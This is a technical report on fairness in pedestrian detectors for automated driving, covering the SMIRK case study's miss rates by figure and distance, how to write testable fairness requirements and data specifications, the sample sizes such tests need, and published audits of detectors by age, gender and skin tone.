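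The assumption of equal numbers is fairly safe because both adults went through the same 616 scenarios, their totals at all distances differ by only 40 images, and the child's count within 50 metres is almost the same as the figure assumed for each adult. The worker's miss rate would be 7% or less only if the worker appeared in at least 64% of the adult images.

These are the resulting miss rates within 50 metres with the check active, counting only images that contain a person:

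| Figure | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 78–87 | 0.3% |
| Child | 249 | 0.9% |
| Construction worker | 2,591–2,600 | 8.9–9.0% |
| All three | 2,927 | 3.4% |

SMIRK still technically meets its requirement, because the 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together. The worker accounts for only a third of the test, and the other two figures are easy to detect, so the worker's miss rate could have reached almost 20% before the overall miss rate exceeded 7%.

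The result is harder to reconcile with the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, including this one. The requirement sets no numerical limit, so no miss rate would clearly violate it. SMIRK would fail if the 7% limit applied separately to each type of appearance.

A fairness test comparing children with adults would also have missed the problem. Within 50 metres, the miss rate is 0.9% for the child and 4.6% for the two adults together, a gap of −3.7 percentage points. A developer who looked only at this gap might conclude that SMIRK is especially good at detecting children and needs no further work. Comparing men with women would have revealed a problem but suggested the wrong cause.

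The full system tests did not reveal the problem either. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time. It avoided a collision in 23, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Four of the encounters involved the construction worker, and the team repeated every encounter with slightly different values, so there were eight tests with the construction worker. If each of these had an independent 9% chance of failure, SMIRK would pass all eight almost half the time (0.91⁸ ≈ 0.47), so the tests are compatible with the higher miss rate.

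Anyone with access to the images can replace the assumption of equal numbers with an exact count. The images are hosted by AI Sweden, a national AI organisation, and are available to its partners. According to Borg and colleagues, the repository contains the complete verification report, and RISE provides a command there for re-running the evaluation.

### Children near and far

Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome part of the test, which is true when all distances are combined. With the runtime check active, SMIRK missed the child in 6.4% of images, compared with 3.8% for the worker and 0.1% for the woman. But nearly all the misses of the child occurred far from the car.

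| Distance | Images of the child | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m | 28,964 | 249 | 0.9% |
| Within 80 m | 50,696 | 294 | 0.6% |
| Beyond 80 m | 16,838 | 4,035 | 24.0% |

Beyond 80 metres, SMIRK missed the two adults about 10 times in nearly 33,700 images, and its miss rate for the child was 24 percentage points higher. The runtime check did not cause this gap, since all the misses it added were closer than 50 metres. Borg and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because a distant child covers very few pixels. This is plausible, but the detector had also never trained on a child, and the test cannot separate the two causes. Including a second child figure in the training images would have helped to separate them.

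Of the 512 false positives for the child, 507 were also far away, beyond 80 metres. In these cases the detector found something where the child was, but its box overlapped the correct one too little to count as a correct detection.

SMIRK's operational design domain excludes distances beyond 80 metres. This is reasonable for a car limited to 70 km/h, because at that speed it is 78 metres from a stationary person four seconds before a collision. If a child were running towards the car at 15 km/h, the distance would be 94 metres, but SMIRK would have another chance to detect the child as the distance shrank.

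The domain may grow, however, and Borg and colleagues recommend SMIRK as a starting point for research on extending it. If the maximum speed rose to 90 km/h, the four-second point would move to 100 metres, and the gap between children and adults would become a practical problem with the same detector.

### How far the case generalises

AI Sweden's dataset page, *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, describes the safety argument and its 34 pieces of evidence as "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals. That claim is too strong even for the simulator. The goals also have a weak basis. The required accuracy of 93% comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS, and the 7% limit on misses is a similar figure that the team adapted from earlier research. Borg and colleagues checked that the 93% figure was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive either number from an acceptable risk of death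 or injury.

The results for the worker show that a careful project can rate fairness high, report results by group, and meet its overall limit on misses while still exceeding that limit for one kind of pedestrian. We cannot infer from them how common this is. The verification set contains more than 67,000 images of the worker, but they all show one figure in one outfit, against scenery in which little moves except the clouds, so they amount to a single sample of construction workers.

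The effect is unlikely to be the same size in real cars. A company would probably include people in work clothes in its training images, and it might use a better runtime check. Borg and colleagues expect data management to be among the parts that would change most in a real vehicle. Track tests would be needed to find out whether real cars have trouble with reflective clothing.

Any check that rejects unfamiliar images can also reject unfamiliar people. But this check rejected the child far less often than the worker, though both were missing from the training data. Each group's share of the training data is therefore not enough to predict which groups a check will affect, so developers need to measure each group's miss rate with the check on.

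The obvious fix for SMIRK would be to add work clothes to the autoencoder's training images. The team would then need another construction worker figure to test the fix, because the autoencoder would have trained on the only one in the simulator.

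## From a fairness requirement to a data specification

SMIRK's developers required enough samples to ensure "AI fairness", a requirement no tester can check. A more precise requirement would be "the miss rate for children shall exceed that for adults by no more than 2 percentage points". It would still need to define who counts as a child, in what conditions the limit applies, and how many children the test data must include before a tester can trust the result. The answers belong in a data specification, which sets out in writing what data to collect, in what proportions, and how to label them.

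### Completing the requirement

Ramadan and colleagues list four things that a fairness requirement should state: the people it protects, the characteristics that should not affect their treatment, any differences in treatment that are still justified, and the notion of fairness. Their example is a loan system that must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Nobody can verify this requirement, because "fairly" could refer to approval rates or to errors, and "financial background" could include a person's address.

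For the pedestrian detector, most of the list is easy to fill in. The requirement protects pedestrians within the operational design domain, the characteristic is age, and the notion of fairness is a small difference in miss rates. Deciding which differences are justified is harder. Children are harder to detect because they are smaller, but their size doesn't justify missing more of them, since a car has to stop for a child 40 metres away just as it does for an adult at that distance. Testers should therefore compare the groups at equal distances.

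Many tests set a minimum height in the image instead, such as the 50 pixels that Li and colleagues used. A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If an adult of 1.75 metres is 50 pixels tall at 60 metres, a child of 1.10 metres reaches 50 pixels only at 60 × 1.10 / 1.75 ≈ 38 metres. Between 38 and 60 metres, such a test includes the adult but not the child.

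A fuller requirement might read: "At the confidence threshold used in the car, and at distances of 10 to 50 metres, the miss rate for children under 13 shall exceed that for older people by no more than 2 percentage points, by day and at night separately." Ramadan and colleagues' list covers the meaning of fairness but not the statistics, so it omits the threshold and the distances. They plan to build software that helps engineers write and check such requirements using a knowledge graph, a network of linked legal and technical concepts. Their paper is a research plan and has no evaluation yet.

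The 2-point limit also needs a justification. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive a detector's limits from a hazard, taking as its example a camera that finds lane markings on a motorway. It starts from the requirement that the car leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours. From this it derives that the error in the car's estimated lane position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row, and then that the model needs a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

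Every number in this chain has a recorded reason, but some reasons are judgements. For failures that persist from image to image, the calculation gave a minimum accuracy of 0.973, which Shahbeigi and colleagues lowered to 0.889 after considering other safeguards and test results. They leave data requirements to future work and do not test a detector against the limits.

The same method could produce a maximum miss rate for children, but not the 2-point gap. A hazard analysis does not determine how much inequality is acceptable, so someone has to decide that and record the reasons.

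### Choosing a reference distribution

Next, the developer must decide what share of the people in the data should be children. The Swedish statistics for ages 0 to 19 that SMIRK's developers used show how widely the answers can differ.

| Reference | Share of children | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 23% | Easy to look up, but includes people who are rarely near traffic |
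| Exposure (people the car will meet) | Unknown | Gives a realistic overall miss rate, but someone has to measure it |
| Casualties | 27% of accidents, 12% of deaths | Puts effort where people were hurt, but reflects human drivers' mistakes |
| Equal shares | 50% | Compares the groups most precisely, but distorts the overall miss rate |

Population and exposure can differ a lot. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) notes that 18% of people in France are under 15, but children made up only 7% of the people in a French set of street photographs. One likely reason is that children are in school during working hours. A car maker could measure exposure by counting the people its cars detect, but if the detector misses children more often than adults, it will underestimate children's exposure.

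Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, give a formula that shows what the choice affects:

overall risk = Σ p(o) × R(o)

Here p(o) is the share of subgroup o in the reference distribution, and R(o) is the model's average error on that subgroup. In a test, changing p(o) changes the overall miss rate but not the miss rate of any subgroup. If the detector misses 9% of children and 7% of adults, the overall rate is 7.2% when 12% of the people are children and 8% when half are, but the gap is 2 points either way. Testers can therefore collect equal numbers from each subgroup and reweight the overall result afterwards. Reweighting the result cannot correct the proportions in the training data, because the detector has already learned from them.

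The mix of conditions within each group does change the gap. In this invented example, testers photographed most of the children by day:

| | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night | Share of images at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 6% | 20% | 10% | 7.4% |
| Adults | 4% | 14% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Gap | 2 points | 6 points | | −0.6 points |

The detector performs worse on children in both conditions and is three times over the limit at night, yet it passes on the overall figures. The specification should therefore require the same mix of light, weather and distance for both groups, or apply the limit to each condition separately.

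### Judging age, gender and skin tone from an image

Street images don't include people's ages, so an annotator has to judge age by eye. Brandão alone labelled every person, counting anyone who seemed not to have reached puberty as a child, and lists the single annotator among the study's limitations. Because an annotator cannot observe gender, as Brandão also points out, the gender label records the annotator's impression of the person's appearance.

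Li and colleagues had two annotators label age and gender independently and brought in an arbitrator when they disagreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For age, κ was between 0.83 and 0.93 in the four datasets. This level is conventionally called "almost perfect", which overstates agreement on a rare group. Suppose two annotators each label 30 people in 1,000 as children. Chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%, so a κ of 0.85 corresponds to an observed agreement of 99.1%, or about nine disagreements. Each annotator therefore labels as children four or five people whom the other labels as adults, about 15% of the group.

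Such errors can make a detector look fairer than it is. If 15% of the people labelled as children are really adults, and the detector finds them as easily as other adults, a true gap of 2.3 points is measured as 0.85 × 2.3 ≈ 1.96 points and the detector passes.

Skin tone is even harder to label. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, sorted people into lighter and darker groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict sunburn. In a trial on a random sample, even the same annotator gave inconsistent answers at different times, largely because many of the cropped images were tiny. The researchers then kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which left 4,979 in the training images. Three online workers labelled each person and could also answer "unknown" or "not a person". The researchers accepted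 a label if two workers agreed, which gave 3,513 people a usable skin-tone label.

The size limit made the labels more consistent but narrowed the test. If a box is 40% as wide as it is tall, 10,000 pixels means a height of about 158 pixels, three times Li and colleagues' minimum. A person that tall in the image is roughly a third as far away as one at that minimum, so the result provides little evidence about distant pedestrians. Li and colleagues used existing skin-tone labels for the same driving dataset. Their label counts exactly match those of Wilson and colleagues' training labels, so any labelling errors probably affect both studies.

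### Writing the rule down

In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part format for such rules. Before labelling starts, the developer and the annotation company fill in a "negotiation card" with the system's goals, the quotas for each group, privacy rules, labels and quality checks. They then write each instruction in a fixed form: when *stimulus*, in *context*, the annotator shall *action*, with *constraint*. Each instruction also has a reason, a link to the card and a test for whether the annotators followed it.

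In this format, a rule for the child requirement could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Links to | Miss-rate gap of at most 2 percentage points |
| Stimulus | A person's head and feet are both visible |
| Context | Any road in the operational design domain, by day or at night |
| Action | Label the person "child", "adult" or "cannot tell" |
| Constraint | Two annotators work independently and a third settles disagreements |
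| Reason | Testers need to score children separately |
| Acceptance criterion | The two annotators agree on at least 80% of the people whom either labels a child |

Testers should also report the miss rate for people labelled "cannot tell". People who are hard to label are often hard to detect, and leaving them out could hide part of the gap.

Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by writing an example for automatic braking in cities and by comparing the format with the 18 types of annotation error described earlier. They conclude that DARS addresses at least one cause of every type. The card covers 29 of the 44 causes and the individual instructions cover 18, which suggests that many errors begin with poor agreement about the task. But the researchers judged this coverage themselves, and some of them had also compiled the list of errors. Nobody has yet measured whether annotators make fewer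 mistakes with DARS.

Peng and colleagues' example card requires at least 5% children, 10% wheelchair users and 15% e-scooter users, but its list of labels omits age, so annotators following it could not confirm that the data met the quota for children. They do say that a full specification would add age groups.

### Dividing the data into three sets

The developer now has to divide the images into training, test and verification sets with enough children in each. Dividing them at random, image by image, would cause the data leakage described earlier. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at one car maker and found that they knew about this problem but understood it differently. Machine-learning engineers described it as a matter of how to split the data, while design and verification engineers thought about whether the data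 represented enough situations, and a fairness requirement needs to cover both.

The usual solution is to keep everything from one drive, or one place, in the same set. The Cityscapes dataset, for example, assigns each city to a single set, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes. Keeping drives whole can spread rare groups unevenly. Suppose 2 of 40 drives pass a school and supply most of the children. If the developer randomly assigns 60% of drives to training and 20% to each of the other two sets, both school drives end up in the same set more than 40% of the time. Distributing the drives with many children across the sets first, and then adding the remaining drives, is safer.

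Repeated testing also leaks information from the verification set into development. A developer who tries 50 versions of a detector on the same children and keeps the one with the smallest gap has partly fitted it to those children. An independent team should therefore hold the verification set until the end, as one did for SMIRK.

### How many children a test needs

The number of children in the verification set depends on the size of the gap that testers want to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

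n per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. For 95% confidence, z₁ is 1.96, which means a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842, which means an 80% chance of noticing the gap if it exists. To tell a miss rate of 7% from one of 9%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.0819) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,900

If 5% of pedestrians are children, testers who collect images at random need about 58,000 pedestrians to find 2,900 children. If only a tenth of the children appear at night, testers need about 580,000 pedestrians to find 2,900 children at night.

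Random collection also yields 19 adults for every child, and using all of them makes the adult miss rate more precise. The test then needs only about 1,700 children, or 33,500 pedestrians in total. The total for the night test falls to about 335,000.

Public datasets are much too small for this. Li and colleagues found 591 children among about 20,000 people in four datasets, and only 68 in the one with only night images. A miss rate of 9% measured on 68 children could be off by seven points by chance. Wilson and colleagues estimated that confirming a five-point gap in average precision between skin-tone groups would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, but their validation set had 387 and 100.

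A car maker has less excuse, because 580,000 images would cost about €450,000 at €0.775 per image, the price used in the earlier estimate for testing a detector.

The usual 80% power is also questionable here. Naqvi and colleagues trace it to treating a false alarm as about four times as serious as missing a real effect. For a pedestrian detector, missing a real gap is arguably the worse mistake. Raising the power to 95% increases the required sample size from 2,900 to about 4,800 per group.

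### Showing that the gap is small enough

A test that finds no significant gap does not prove that the detector meets the requirement, because a small test rarely finds anything significant. To show compliance, testers have to rule out a gap of more than 2 points. Drug researchers face the same task when they want to show that a cheaper drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The formula is nearly the same, but the bottom line becomes (2 points − true gap)², so the numbers rise steeply as the true gap approaches the limit. These figures assume that the detector misses 7% of adults, with equal groups, 80% power and a 2.5% risk of passing a detector that is exactly at the limit:

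| True miss rate for children | True gap | Children needed | Pedestrians needed if 5% are children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0 points | 2,600 | 51,000 |
| 8% | 1 point | 10,900 | 218,000 |
| 8.5% | 1.5 points | 44,900 | 897,000 |
| 9% | 2 points | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A developer who aims for a gap of 1.9 points will almost certainly be unable to prove that the detector complies. Aiming for a gap near zero makes the detector fairer and greatly reduces the amount of data needed for the test.

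### Why video frames count for less

The formula assumes that the 2,900 pictures are independent observations, but misses tend to repeat from one image to the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes this to lasting features of the object and its surroundings. A car that films a child for three seconds at ten images a second produces 30 pictures, so 2,900 pictures collected this way from fewer than 100 children would not meet the assumption.

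Naqvi and colleagues give a correction for observations that come in clusters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of images per child, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, runs from 0 if results for the same child are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. Testers multiply the required number of images by the design effect. With 30 images per child:

| ICC | Design effect | Images of children needed | Different children needed |
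|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,900 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 45,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 79,000 | 2,600 |

If the misses are strongly correlated, filming each child for longer does almost nothing to reduce the number of children needed. Children on a school outing may also have similar clothing, lighting and backgrounds, so observations of different children are not always independent.

The derivation by Shahbeigi and colleagues shows how easily the independence assumption can enter a specification. They allow the lane detector to report no marking in up to 79.8% of images, while limiting the risk of 94 such images in a row to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The 79.8% limit matches that target if the images are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Real gaps in lane markings last for many images, so long runs would be far more common than this calculation implies. Shahbeigi and colleagues do allow for such correlation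 in another of their limits.

Consecutive misses also matter more for safety than isolated ones. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle in more than about 75% of images did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. The 75% figure may not apply to a child who steps into the road, but the result is a good reason to count encounters instead of images. The specification could count each child once, as missed if the detector fails to find the child in, say, five images in a row.

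### Targeted collection and synthetic images

Driving past schools at the end of the school day is the simplest way to find more children. If 30% of the pedestrians there are children, testers need about 9,700 pedestrians instead of 58,000. But these children will mostly be in groups, in daylight and on the pavement, so testers will learn little about detecting a child who runs out alone between parked cars. The adults in the comparison should come from the same streets, or the gap between children and adults will partly reflect differences between places.

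Developers can also generate the missing images. Moustafa and colleagues propose a cycle in which engineers divide the operational design domain by attributes such as weather and distance, test the detector on synthetic images of each combination, and look for combinations where it performs badly or where there are too few data to tell. They then add synthetic images of the weak combinations to the real training data, retrain the detector and test it again.

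The number of combinations grows quickly. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations, although 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values from different attributes. Those 16 can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a half-hidden child at night. Moustafa and colleagues therefore suggest covering combinations of three or more values where safety depends on them.

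Synthetic images are cheap and put no child in danger, but they differ from real ones, so a detector may learn to recognise computer-generated children and still miss real children. The final test therefore has to use real images. Adding more images will not eliminate every miss, because an image of a child almost entirely hidden behind a van may not contain enough information to detect the child. The proposal is only a concept, and no experiments show how much it would reduce any gap.

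### When balanced data are not enough

A detector trained on equal numbers of children and adults may still miss more children than adults. Brandão's reasons are that children are smaller and that their postures vary more, because they run, play and bend down to pick things up. Equal numbers might therefore give the detector fewer examples of each posture for children than for adults. More images of running children could help with posture, but a distant child will still cover few pixels, and fixing that may require a better camera.

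Data shares are therefore a means of meeting the requirement and cannot replace it. If the gap remains after the developer has met every quota, the next step is to group the children the system missed by distance, posture and visibility, and collect more examples of the conditions that stand out.

The specification also needs a maximum miss rate for children, because a limit on the gap alone could accept a detector that misses many children or reject the one that misses the fewest. A detector that misses 30% of children and 29% of adults would meet the 2-point requirement. In Brandão's comparison, the most accurate detector had a large gap between children and adults but still found more children than the next-best one.

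### Labels and privacy

Developers can measure a gap only if they record the traits that privacy law protects. Ramadan and colleagues call this a legal conundrum in the EU, although the law has the narrow exception described earlier. Brandão notes that some countries may also have special rules against photographing children.

Blurring faces only partly solves the problem. In Peng and colleagues' example, the developer blurs every face before the annotators see the images. Annotators can still see height and clothing, but they lose much of the information they need to judge age, gender and skin tone. A small team with restricted access could label the original images, then blur the faces before passing on the images and labels.

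For some purposes, the developer can avoid using the sensitive trait. A laser scanner can measure a person's height, so the requirement could compare people shorter than 1.4 metres with taller ones. Nobody would have to guess anyone's age, and the shorter group would include many wheelchair users. Skin tone has no such harmless substitute.

Ramadan and colleagues plan to use synthetic data that reproduce relevant statistical patterns without involving real people. Synthetic data protect privacy, but they cannot show whether a detector misses more real people with darker skin. Tests with paid volunteers on a closed road could show this. Volunteers can also state their own age and consent to the use of their images, with parents consenting for children. Recruiting 2,900 children would take a lot of work, but for the night test it may be easier than photographing 580,000 strangers.

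## Audits of pedestrian detectors by age, gender and skin tone

Researchers have audited many existing detectors for differences in performance between groups. The audits consistently find that detectors miss children more often than adults. Gender makes little difference in daylight, and the results for skin tone conflict. The gap for children is harder to explain than to measure, because children differ from adults in size and behaviour as well as age.

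### How an audit works

An auditor takes detectors that someone else has trained and runs them on street images, ideally ones that played no part in the training. Annotators label the people in the images by group, and the auditor calculates a miss rate for each group. A statistical test then checks whether chance could explain the difference. A common choice is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

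Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people, and p is the miss rate for both groups together. If the detector's true miss rate is the same for both groups, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of tests, so auditors call a value outside that range significant. In the earlier invented test, the detector missed 25 of 100 children and 90 of 900 adults, which gives z = 0.15 / 0.034 ≈ 4.5.

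A significant result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show the cause. The children in the images may also have been further away, more often hidden or differently dressed than the adults.

### The first audits, in 2019

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* tested eight ready-made versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, on American driving images. It measured average precision instead of the miss rate. When a predicted box had to overlap the annotated one by at least 50%, average precision was 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. When the overlap had to be at least 75%, the figures were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

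An inaccurate box can matter for safety. A box with the right width but only 60% of the right height passes the loose rule and fails the strict one. If a car estimated distance from this box's height, it would judge a person 30 metres away to be 50 metres away.

The researchers also checked whether darker-skinned people appeared in harder scenes. Under the strict rule, the gap remained (74.6% against 62.1%) when they excluded partly hidden people. The gap reversed at night, but the night images contained only 15 darker-skinned people. The main objection to the whole study is its small sample, a weakness also evident from its own sample-size estimate.

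Brandão compared 33 detectors, most of them older designs, on street photographs not taken from cars. All of the 24 most accurate detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 7 percentage points. Across all 33 detectors, the average gap was 4 points. (The paper prints "0.04 percentage points", but its other figures show this is a fraction.) The detectors also missed women about one point more often than men, but this difference was not significant.

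This audit had even fewer people in its smaller group, about 41 children out of 589 people, so a gap of 4 points amounts to roughly two children. The significance test treated each detector's score as a separate observation. Its result (p = 0.043) is evidence that the pattern is consistent across detectors, but all 33 were tested on the same children, and a different sample of children might have given a different gap.

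### Eight detectors on driving images

*Bias Behind the Wheel*, also released as *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, is the most thorough audit by age on driving images. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets, three European and one American. Annotators added 20,115 labels for age and 16,070 for gender, and the study used 3,513 existing labels for skin tone.

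On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points (printed as "20.14%" in the paper). They missed women more often than men by 1.19 points, and lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people by 0.44 points.

The detectors differ greatly from one another, which the averages do not show. The adult figures below come from a check that Li and colleagues ran on a random 80% of the adults. The gaps are calculated before rounding.

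| Detector | Type | Children missed | Adults missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 42.5% | 12.7% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | General | 44.3% | 14.3% | 30.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 26.1% | 5.2% | 20.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 26.6% | 5.1% | 21.5 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 53.5% | 36.4% | 17.1 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 50.4% | 37.5% | 12.9 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 46.5% | 33.2% | 13.4 |
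| PRNet | Pedestrian | 61.3% | 44.4% | 16.9 |

CSP has the smallest gap, yet it misses half of the children, about twice as many as Faster R-CNN does.

The miss rates depend heavily on the confidence threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested ALFNet on a different set of European images. ALFNet missed 34% of pedestrians when only boxes scoring at least 0.25 were counted, and 7% when every box was counted. The specialised detectors in the table may therefore look worse than the general ones partly because they give lower scores. A developer would set a separate threshold for each detector.

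The gap for children is still hard to dismiss as chance. In an earlier version of the study, Li and colleagues found that detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and significantly larger in 30. Because the data included few children, the later version adds a check in which the researchers removed up to 80% of the adults at random, and the gap remained. This check is weak because removing adults at random changes the share of adults a detector misses only by chance, and it leaves the number of children at 591. It also doesn't show how the detectors would perform if they had been trained on more children.

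### Night, contrast and rain

The gap for children was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 points at night. Both are larger than the overall gap of 20.14 points because, as in the earlier day-and-night example, night images contain more than a fifth of the adults but only about an eighth of the children.

Whether darkness widens the gap is less certain. The night figure comes from only about 70 children, so a single detector's measured miss rate could be off by 11 percentage points by chance.

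The evidence on gender at night is stronger, because the night images show similar numbers of men and women, more than 1,200 of each. In the earlier version, the eight detectors missed 40.05% of women and 36.55% of men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. During the day, the two rates were nearly equal. The cause is unknown. Clothing could be a factor, but the annotators did not record it.

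Detection and fairness are both better by day than at night. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could improve both by brightening images and raising their contrast before passing them to the detector. That idea needs its own experiment, because day and night images also differ in who is on the street and where they stand, and software cannot restore detail that the camera did not record in the dark.

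Their results for contrast give the idea little support. They divided the images into three levels of contrast and describe the highest as the fairest. The gap for children was 18.08 points at the highest level, 21.05 in the middle and 18.32 at the lowest. The gap is almost the same at the highest and lowest levels, and the percentages imply that the high-contrast images included only 76 children.

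In rain, three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a significant gap for children, and Li and colleagues say that rain may reduce bias. However, the average gap hardly changed, at 21.28 points in dry weather and 21.57 in rain. The published percentages imply that the rainy images contained only 20 children and 617 adults. PRNet missed 15 of those children (75%) and 329 of the adults (53.3%), so

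z = 0.217 / √[0.54 × 0.46 × (1/20 + 1/617)] ≈ 1.91

This falls just short of 1.96, even though PRNet's gap was slightly larger in rain than in dry weather. The gap was harder to confirm in rain mainly because those images included so few children, compared with more than 400 in dry weather.

### Conflicting results on skin tone

Li and colleagues' result for skin tone changed completely between versions. The first version, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported a miss rate 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. Nearly all of this gap came from two detectors. YOLOX missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people and 8.08% of lighter-skinned people, while RetinaNet missed 38.78% and 10.76%. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a percentage point.

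In the later version, YOLOX misses fewer than 5% of darker-skinned people at every level of contrast. The miss rates for children also changed for all four general detectors but stayed exactly the same for the four pedestrian detectors, so Li and colleagues evidently re-ran or re-scored the general ones. In the earlier version, two different networks missed exactly the same share of darker-skinned people, which was odd and may have been a sign of a processing error. The original result is still in circulation. For instance, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) cites it as evidence that darker-skinned pedestrians are at greater risk.

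Several other tests have used general photographs, which show more people with dark skin than European driving datasets do. *FACET* (2023) introduced 32,000 images in which trained annotators from six countries judged each person's skin tone on a ten-point scale. Pathiraja and colleagues used it to test DETR, a transformer-based detector. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a more recent detector, YOLO11, on FACET and a second set of photographs. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports results on FHIBE, a dataset built by Sony's researchers with 10,318 images of 1,981 people who consented to its use and provided their own descriptions.

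| Test | Which group the detectors found more easily |
|---|---|
| *FACET*, Faster R-CNN | Lighter, by 1.9 points of recall under the loose rule and 4.6 under the strict rule |
| Pathiraja and colleagues, DETR on FACET images | Lighter in the full set, but darker in images where everyone has the same skin tone |
| *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, YOLO11 | Little difference, with opposite trends in the two sets |
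| Xiang and colleagues, detectors on FHIBE | Darker |

Like the 2019 result, the *FACET* result shows a larger gap for tight boxes than for loose ones. Under the loose rule, recall was only slightly lower for the darkest skin tone (96.5%) than for the lightest (98.4%), but the miss rate more than doubled, from 1.6% to 3.5%. Nearly all of the decline occurs at the two darkest tones, so an audit that only divides people into "lighter" and "darker" could miss it.

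The results probably conflict because the groups differ in other ways from one set of photographs to the next. Xiang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN did better when more of a person's body was visible. Among people whose bodies were mostly visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone. The reversal that Pathiraja and colleagues found suggests that the result also depends on who else is in the picture, although choosing only images with one skin tone may also have changed the scenes.

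Together, these tests do not support a general claim that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. They also do not rule out a sizeable gap in a particular car, especially for people with very dark skin at night, whom few of the tests included.

### Why detectors might miss smaller people

A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so a detector can miss children more often even if its training data are perfectly balanced. The example below assumes that a detector's miss rate depends only on a person's height in the image. It uses the same camera as before, a 1.75-metre adult, a 1.10-metre child and invented miss rates.

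| Height in the image | Miss rate at any age | Distance of the adult | Distance of the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels or more | 5% | Up to 30 m | Up to 19 m |
| 75–100 pixels | 20% | 30–40 m | 19–25 m |
| 50–75 pixels | 40% | 40–60 m | 25–38 m |

If people are spread evenly between 10 and 38 metres from the car, the detector misses about 9% of the adults and 24% of the children, even though its miss rate is the same for adults and children who appear the same height in the image.

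This kind of gap is as dangerous as one caused by unbalanced data, and the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Suppose the detector first finds each person when they are 75 pixels tall, which happens at 40 metres for the adult and 25 metres for the child. At 70 km/h, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes hard (at 8 m/s²) needs about 33 metres to stop. The car would stop in time for the adult but hit the child at about 40 km/h.

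Li and colleagues favour size as the explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults. In their data, both children and the people the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes. This makes the explanation plausible, but a fairer test would compare children with adults who are equally tall in the image.

Size may not explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues' 50-pixel minimum already excludes the most distant children. In the invented example, this would give a miss rate of 22% for adults up to 60 metres away and 24% for children up to 38 metres away, a gap of about 2 points. The real gap was 20 points even after this exclusion. The example is too simple to prove that there is another cause, but the exclusion should have considerably reduced the effect of size.

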